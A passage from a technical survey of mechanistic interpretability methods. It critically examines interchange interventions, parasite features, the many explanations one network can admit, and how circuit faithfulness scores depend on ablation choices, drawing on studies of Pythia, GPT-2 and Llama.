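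The results on language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Yet a nonlinear map gave 100% IIA at every size, even with the random weights the models had before training.

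These random networks can't do the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still get a perfect score because IIA is measured only on patched runs, where the map can make up for the network's inability to do the task.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose internal variable is a copy of the first input, and IIA stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. A map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% IIA on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it could not get above 55% even on the training set. The lookup table was apparently too large for the map to learn.

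### Linear maps and new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, and came close to 100% only at the end. A test of what the model has learned should behave this way. But the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so part of the score may have come from the map rather than the model.

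Linearity is also an assumption about how networks store information, and there is growing evidence that some networks store some variables nonlinearly. A linear map would miss those variables. A more flexible map might find them, but it might also appear to find variables that the network doesn't store, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers never settled a similar argument about the right complexity for probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations.

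Another response is to require that the map work on new inputs. This should rule out the lookup table in the proof, which is an extreme case of overfitting, but how strict the test is depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, and the random networks still passed. When Sutter and colleagues also used different names in the two sets, they could no longer find a working map for the random network. On the trained network, a nonlinear map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. This is the best evidence in the study that the method can distinguish a trained network from a random one, though it comes from one model size and one layer.

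Philosophers encountered this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton if we can choose which physical states stand for which computational ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept causal abstraction as the basis for saying that a system implements a computation, and argue that the questions this raises are best approached through generalisation and prediction. This approach handles the lookup table well, because its maker must already know the algorithm's answer to every mixture and so learns nothing from the network. But it leaves open how far a map has to generalise. Testing on new sentences was not enough in the Pythia case, and another task might require more than new names.

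### Patching through a path the network doesn't use

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that patching a direction can produce exactly the expected change in output by activating a normally inactive path.

A wrong explanation can pass the causal tests even in a network with three hidden neurons. Suppose that on input *x* the neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and that the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is then always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is always zero.

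With a base input of *x* = 1 and a source input of *x* = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch only the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Their sum is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the patch adds 2 to each and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as it would be if the patched direction carried *x*. But neither of the first two neurons contributes to the output in a normal run.

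Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this is not enough to make an explanation wrong. A network may write a variable along a direction that later layers only partly read. In the example, the network writes *x* along the first and third neurons together. Patching that direction also changes the disconnected first neuron, but the direction is still a sensible description of where *x* is. They also pointed out that a direction found by DAS still lets a researcher predict and control the output.

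The reply seems right that changing something later layers ignore doesn't prove that a result is an illusion. But the patch to the first two neurons works only because it sets the second neuron to 2, a value it never otherwise takes. This should matter a lot to someone who wants to know how the network normally computes its output, though it may not matter to someone who wants a way to control that output.

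### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem, in which both directions can be active in normal runs. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, while the other steers the output but is unrelated to that distinction. An alignment map that joins the two creates a "parasite feature", which looks like a causal variable.

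The first example is a thought experiment. English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. The experiment starts with a language model that gets this agreement right and adds one neuron, whose activation is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

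Suppose the model also has a direction for number, where positive values lead to "are" and negative values to "is". We can write each activation as a pair, with gender first and number second. "The man next to the counter" might be (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), so the model outputs "is" for both. Patching from the woman to the man along the direction halfway between the two axes adds 1 to each coordinate. The man's activation becomes (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

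This example needs only a rotation. With a general linear map, the effect is easier to produce. Swapping one coordinate of such a map changes the base activations like this:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} \rangle\, w$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far source and base differ along the direction *r*, and the patch moves the base along *w* in proportion to that difference. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same direction, but in a general linear map they can differ. A patch can then measure a difference in gender and use it to change grammatical number, amplifying the change as much as necessary.

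Sutter and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. Let *D* be the smallest difference between the groups along *r*, and *s* the largest difference within a group. Let *F* be a shift in the steering direction that is large enough to change the output from any starting point, and *n* the smallest distance from any starting point to the boundary where the output changes. If each unit of difference along *r* produces a shift of *k* in the steering direction, the map needs

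$$\frac{F}{D} < k < \frac{n}{s}$$

Swaps then change the output exactly when they are between the groups. A rotation can fail in the same way, but the groups must be further apart to begin with because a rotation can't amplify the separation between them.

This result has limited reach. The proof shows that a swap within a group leaves the output unchanged, so the explanation correctly predicts the output after the swap only if it already predicts the unpatched output. The gender rule fails this check because it predicts "are" for every sentence about a woman, while the model outputs "is". Parasite features are therefore most dangerous when the false explanation also predicts the model's unpatched outputs.

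### Agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation to look for parasite features in trained models. Each map rotates the activations, applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates, and then swaps one of those two.

The researchers first looked for the false gender rule in Pythia-1b, where the more flexible maps had strong effects in many layers, and then in two other models. Their score is the natural log of the factor by which a patch multiplies the odds of the intended verb form over the original one. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 (a factor of about 17) with a more flexible map and 2.03 (about 8) with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46. So in at least one model, a rotation was enough to make gender appear to control verbs. The true rule, which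 uses grammatical number, scored 4.3 in Pythia-1b.

No researcher would have proposed the gender rule, so this result does little harm by itself. The addition experiment is more worrying because it tests a hypothesis from an existing interpretability benchmark, that Llama 3.1 8B might use a variable for carrying the one. The model gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model has such a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

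Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same "carry" variable change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Nobody thinks the model adds 3 when it carries, so the map for 10 working is very weak evidence that the model uses this variable to add 10.

They also removed the two coordinates found with the map. Accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on these coordinates to carry, it should have made many more mistakes. Models can compensate for parts they lose, so this result is not conclusive, but it agrees with the test with the numbers from 1 to 9.

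A plot of the two coordinates also showed that, for the real rule about number, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For gender and for carrying, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it could be stored in a nonlinear form. The definition of a parasite feature is also partly informal. It requires two directions to operate independently, and Sutter and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for that. Grammar is enough to identify the parasite feature in the gender example, because gender doesn't affect verb number. Carrying does affect the tens digit, so the case for a parasite feature there has to rest on the experiments.

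Requiring the map to work on new inputs doesn't solve this problem either. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews of food or entertainment and trained a map to make the topic control whether the model called the review positive or negative. They tested the map with nouns and adjectives absent from the training data. Patches between the two topics still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Testing on new words exposes a map that has memorised its training examples, but a parasite feature uses real directions in the network, which are still there when the words change.

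### Many explanations for the same network

Even when an explanation has a simple map and a perfect score, other explanations may score just as well. Researchers can check every candidate if the network is small enough. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

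One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both conditions. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then accepts either. If both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are 1 and 0 in the first algorithm, and 0 and 0 in the second. Méloux and colleagues searched the network for both algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each.

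They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network and then asking what those parts compute. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

These numbers depend on what counts as the same interpretation. Méloux and colleagues ignored trivial differences, such as exchanging the labels 0 and 1, but they counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. That choice is debatable, because a network can store a value twice, and then both locations are correct. It is harder to reconcile two different algorithms that both have perfect scores.

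Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 8 to 3,700 when the search started with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started with circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

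These networks are tiny, and nobody can enumerate every explanation of a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to go away in large models should explain why. That seems fair, especially since researchers have also found several circuits for a single task in language models.

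### Choosing between explanations

Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it is also unclear why one extra neuron should count against an otherwise good explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. Measuring the full causal abstraction error from the previous section does something similar by disturbing those parts. This would rule out some of the rival explanations, but more than one might remain.

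Another approach is to compare an explanation with specific alternatives, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent brain activity because they left out a standard statistical correction. Interpretability methods can be checked in a similar way on random networks. If a method finds an algorithm in a random network, finding the same algorithm in a trained one is weak evidence for the explanation.

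The experiments above show why the choice of alternative matters. For the nonlinear maps on Pythia, the right comparison was a random network, which showed that a perfect score on familiar names was not evidence for the explanation. A random network would be a poor test for parasite features, because they use directions that exist in the trained network. For those features, the useful comparison was a nonsense explanation of the same network, such as a carry that adds 3. Both comparisons take little work compared with finding an explanation, so there seems to be little reason to publish a high IIA without them, although they can only rule out alternatives that somebody thought of.

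One can also deny that there has to be a single right explanation, a pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues take seriously in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, perhaps it doesn't matter that another would work equally well.

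The pragmatic view is convincing for XOR, because the two algorithms agree on all four inputs and choosing the wrong one could only mislead someone who wanted to edit the network. It is less convincing for a language model, where two explanations may agree on every prompt that anyone has tried and disagree about one that matters for safety. An explanation can also give control without accurate predictions. A researcher can use the gender rule to control the verb, but will get wrong predictions from it about what the model will write. When two explanations both pass the causal tests, the most useful next step is probably to look for an input on which they disagree and run the model on it.

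## Scoring a circuit by activation patching

Interchange interventions test what a part of a network computes, but most evidence for circuits in language models comes from a simpler test that only checks whether the circuit contains enough of the right parts. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the model, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. The result is usually a single number, the circuit's faithfulness score.

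### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which investigated how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes it about 35 times as likely as the subject.

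A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, out of 144, that seem to do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the head's route to the part they were studying, and looked for heads where this changed the logit gap.

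| Class of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that information to signal, at the second "John", where the first one was |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repeat |
| S-inhibition | Carries these signals to the end of the prompt and steers the name movers away from "John" |
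| Name mover | Attends from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Also attends to names, but lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are ablated, but normally doesn't |

There are three name movers, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads and eight backup name movers. The remaining nine heads belong to the other three classes.

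To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output over prompts with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs intact. The logit gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A smaller circuit, which omitted the backup and negative name movers among other heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit gap, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation.

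Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness because a faithful circuit can still leave out part of what the model does. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful but misses half of the mechanism. Removing that copy from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit then fails while the model still works. Wang and colleagues removed many sets of heads in this way. The circuit and the model stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit gap.

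The circuit did better on minimality, which requires every head in it to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation, usually with related heads already gone, in which removing that head changed the logit gap by at least 1% of its original size. So the first results were mixed, although the circuit was the most detailed account yet of a natural behaviour in a language model.

### The normalised score

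Even with every component ablated, a model may still slightly prefer the right answer. Later studies therefore usually subtract this baseline:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(\text{circuit}) - F(\text{empty})}{F(\text{model}) - F(\text{empty})}$$

Here *F* is some measure of behaviour, averaged over prompts, and "empty" means the model with everything ablated. If *F* is 4 for the intact model, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the score is 2/3. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the intact model on average.

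The usual choice for *F* is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every token *v* in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{\text{circuit}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{model}}(v)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{model}}(v)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(v)}$$

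KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the normalised score becomes one minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence to the empty circuit's. A circuit that gives "Mary" a much higher logit than "John", but gives "the" a higher logit than either, could score well on logit difference and badly on KL divergence.

With logit difference, a circuit can also score above 1 by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Whether that is good depends on the purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, note that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding parts that help with a task and for finding all parts that affect it. They propose a separate measure for each. Let *f*(*k*) be the score of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction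 *k* of the model's connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero. If a method's circuits score 1.2 at almost every size, its CPR is about 1.2, which looks better than the 1 that a perfect imitation of the model would get. Its CMD is about 0.2, because the excess counts as an error. CMD is more relevant for anyone who wants to know what the model does, including when it does something undesirable. Both measures cover many circuit sizes, so a method can't look good just because someone chose a convenient cutoff. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that adopted them.

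### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Computing any of these scores requires replacing the activations outside the circuit with other values. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with their average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with their values on another prompt.

Suppose a head's output encodes both that the next word is a name and that the name is "Mary". Setting the output to zero removes both pieces of information. Replacing it with its average over prompts with other names removes "Mary" but preserves the information that a name comes next, because that is the same in every prompt. Resampling the output from one of those prompts also preserves this information, but replaces "Mary" with a different name. So under zero ablation, a circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while under the other two methods it only needs the components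 that select the right name.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example where the correct circuit is known. A tiny transformer, compiled from a program, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them unchanged. An earlier study tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit, which they all recovered perfectly.

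Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. In another task, a model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When everything was mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When everything was resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because it gave the other athlete's sport. Under both methods a circuit has to supply the right answer, but under resampling it also has to overcome evidence for a wrong one.

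None of the three is always best. Zero is an arbitrary value, and using it may remove a roughly constant input that later parts of the network rely on, as may happen with attention sinks (tokens that receive most of a head's attention regardless of their meaning). An average may be a value that no prompt produces. Resampled values occur in normal runs, but perhaps never alongside the other activations in the patched run.

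These choices greatly affect the score. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. When they varied the method for the indirect object circuit, which originally scored 87%, some variants gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores than ablating them only where the circuit doesn't use them. The number of prompts in the average also affected the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), switching between preserving whole components and preserving only particular connections changed accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

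*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the indirect object circuit and reported a normalised score of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. Neither score is wrong, but readers can learn very little from either without knowing the ablation method.

### Perfect averages from imperfect predictions

A good average can also hide poor results on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the empty circuit's is 0. If the circuit gives 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other, it scores 1.5 and 0.5, which average to a perfect 1.0. If it gives 10 and −2, the average is still 1.0, but the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit on the second prompt.

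Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores become extreme when the model barely prefers the right name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. For the same reason, averaging the single-prompt scores gives a higher result than the method Wang and colleagues used, which divides the circuit's average preference for the right name by the model's. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel out in an average, but a low average can still hide a few large divergences.

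In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these cases directly. For each of three known circuits, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of resampled activations and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's output for all one million pairs. One of the three, the docstring circuit, comes from a small transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

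| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than (years) | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability below 1%. Part of the divergence comes from the strict setup, in which the resampled prompt could involve a different object and place as well as different names. The average alone doesn't show how the three circuits differ. In the year circuit's ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. The indirect object circuit did worst when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that heads outside the circuit become important for some objects.

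Zhang and colleagues found more evidence of this by studying the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, where the circuit usually chose the correct name. A rule that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on more than 99% of all prompts and explain none of its errors, so overall agreement gives almost no information about those errors.

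The model's errors may be near-ties, which any small disturbance would flip, so Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. This narrowed the gap for several other tasks, but some gap remained for every indirect object circuit they tested. They also added 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of errors.

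This extension reproduced 137 additional errors, and the object word contributed to many of them. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. The original explanation gives the object no role. Leaving it out hardly affects the average score because the object matters mainly on the rare prompts where the model fails.

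### Testing a circuit against its ideal

A score of 0.87 is also hard to interpret without a standard for comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher task score.
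- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to the performance of the intact model.
- **Minimality:** removing a connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, but the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The indirect object and year circuits failed all three.

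A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it always scores only slightly below the model, because the test measures how often one beats the other, not by how much. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect object and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the two circuits contain something important. But they also contain unneeded connections, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

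### When other heads take over

Self-repair also makes ablation results hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers copied the name instead. The drop after an ablation can therefore be much smaller than what the ablated part contributes in a normal run.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair, which is how much later parts of a model compensate when a head is ablated. If the head's output directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it overcompensated, so that the model did better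 without the head.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without dropout. Some of it seems to be a side effect of the model dividing the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, but stress that the figure is rough. The negative name movers also contribute. They lower the logits of names that earlier heads have copied, and they do this less when there is less copying. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object task.

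Rushing and Nanda think researchers can usually still find the main parts of a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads of moderate importance are easier to misjudge. Self-repair is a more serious problem for anyone trying to remove a behaviour by disabling its circuit, since a backup that does nothing in normal runs may restore the behaviour.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

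Automatic methods can propose many circuits for one task, and researchers often use faithfulness to choose among them. This works only if better circuits get higher scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing circuits of equal size, so that no circuit had an advantage from keeping more of the model.

They scored each circuit with two measures. The faithfulness score, *F*, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the circuit on 100 prompts, under zero, mean or resample ablation. The behavioural measure, *Q*, is how often the circuit's answer matches the intact model's on 100 other prompts, including when the model is wrong. For the year task, *Q* instead counts how often the circuit picks a later year. *Q* always uses resample ablation, with activations from three other prompts in turn.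 A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower *Q* has the higher *F*.

Geng and colleagues made variants of published circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. On four tasks in ordinary trained models, resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of variants. On the year task, the rate was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score had a *Q* 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

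They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods on the same tasks. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the results when *F* also used resampling:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in *Q* when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
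| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

Geng and colleagues blame the ablation. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may then score well because it copes with the replacements, rather than because it works as the model does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and meant losing at least half a percentage point of *Q*. They restored some of the original outside signals, left the circuits unchanged, and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. It did in 96 of the 100 pairs, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough.

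The 96 reversals show that the choice of signals to replace can determine which circuit ranks higher. They are weaker evidence of how often this choice explains misranking in general, because the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and needed only one to reverse the ranking. A useful comparison would be how often the same search reverses correctly ranked pairs. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may carry information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

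A larger problem is that *Q* uses resampling too, so it also measures the circuit in an altered network. The jump to 53.4% on the year task shows that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which circuit is better, but not that resampling is right. When both measures use resampling, the main difference is that *F* compares whole distributions and *Q* compares single answers. The losses are also small. With 100 prompts and three sources of activations for each, one percentage point is three answers out of 300, so chance may explain some of these reversals. Small differences in faithfulness seem a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another, and rankings based on zero ablation seem especially doubtful.

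### What a high score supports

A score near 1 is evidence that the circuit produces about the same average output as the whole model, on prompts like those tested and with the kind of ablation used. This helps researchers decide which parts to study next. Even with a high score, other circuits might do as well, the circuit might behave differently from the model on individual prompts, and its parts might not do what the researchers say they do.

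Repeating the test with other ablation methods is the easiest way to strengthen the claim. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results from several methods for this reason, along with other checks. Ablating the circuit itself, as Hanna and colleagues did for the year task, is also worthwhile. In the version used by *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit scores 1 when everything else is ablated and 0 when only the circuit is. Self-repair can distort the second score, so a circuit that fails this test may still contain important parts.

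Reporting the spread of scores takes more prompts, but not an unreasonable number. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 96th percentile of 1,282 random samples is, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the true 95th percentile, and that bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 samples. Neither bound limits how badly the circuit does on the remaining inputs, so a researcher should also search for failures and report separately how many of the model's own errors the circuit reproduces.

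Unlike these checks, causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests what the individual parts do. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. If a head supposedly detects whether a number is even, its activation on 4 should be interchangeable with its activation on 18. Any change in the output counts against the explanation. The full method treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical for large models.

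Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict new behavior. The indirect object circuit detects repeated names, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating the correct name as well should confuse the model. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. On these prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. Even so, the experiment tested the explanation on the intact model, so ablation could not distort the result.

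## Components, connections and the many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher defines the circuit by its components or by the connections between them. The same circuit can pass a test under one definition and fail it under the other. GPT-2 small has 156 components (attention heads and MLPs), and because later components can use the output of every earlier one, it has about 32,500 connections, counting each input to a head separately.

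### Keeping components or keeping connections

In a component-level test, the researcher keeps the full output of the circuit's components and ablates the output of all other components. In a connection-level test, the researcher keeps only the connections in the circuit, so a component may send its normal output to one later component and an ablated value to another.

Suppose a network has four components. A reads a number from the input and sends it to B and C, which both pass it on to D. D adds the two numbers it receives and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 8. The clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 0. An automatic search finds every connection except A→C.

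| Test | B receives | C receives | D's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Component-level | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Connection-level | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |

Because A is in the circuit, the component-level test keeps all of A's outgoing connections, including the one missing from the circuit's diagram. The circuit therefore passes even though the network needs that missing connection.

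Component-level tests are still useful to someone who plans to switch heads on or off, because they show whether a set of heads is enough to produce the behaviour when information can pass freely between them. But a component-level score is weak evidence for a diagram of connections. Miller and colleagues point out this mismatch in the best-known case, the indirect object circuit, which Wang and colleagues specified by its connections but scored by whole heads.

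### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to study how much the choice matters. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and should continue with the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, and added a mixed set of words sampled in proportion to frequency. They ran the search method ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

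The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model. Someone who compared only the diagrams could conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently.

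Transfer tests gave little support for this. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five sets and added those found for only one band. Connections specialised for rare words should mainly help with rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random connections added 1 point. Across the five models, the benefit on other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit on their own band. This small advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. Interchange interventions gave similar results. In the four larger models, IIA between bands was at least 94%, almost the same as within bands.

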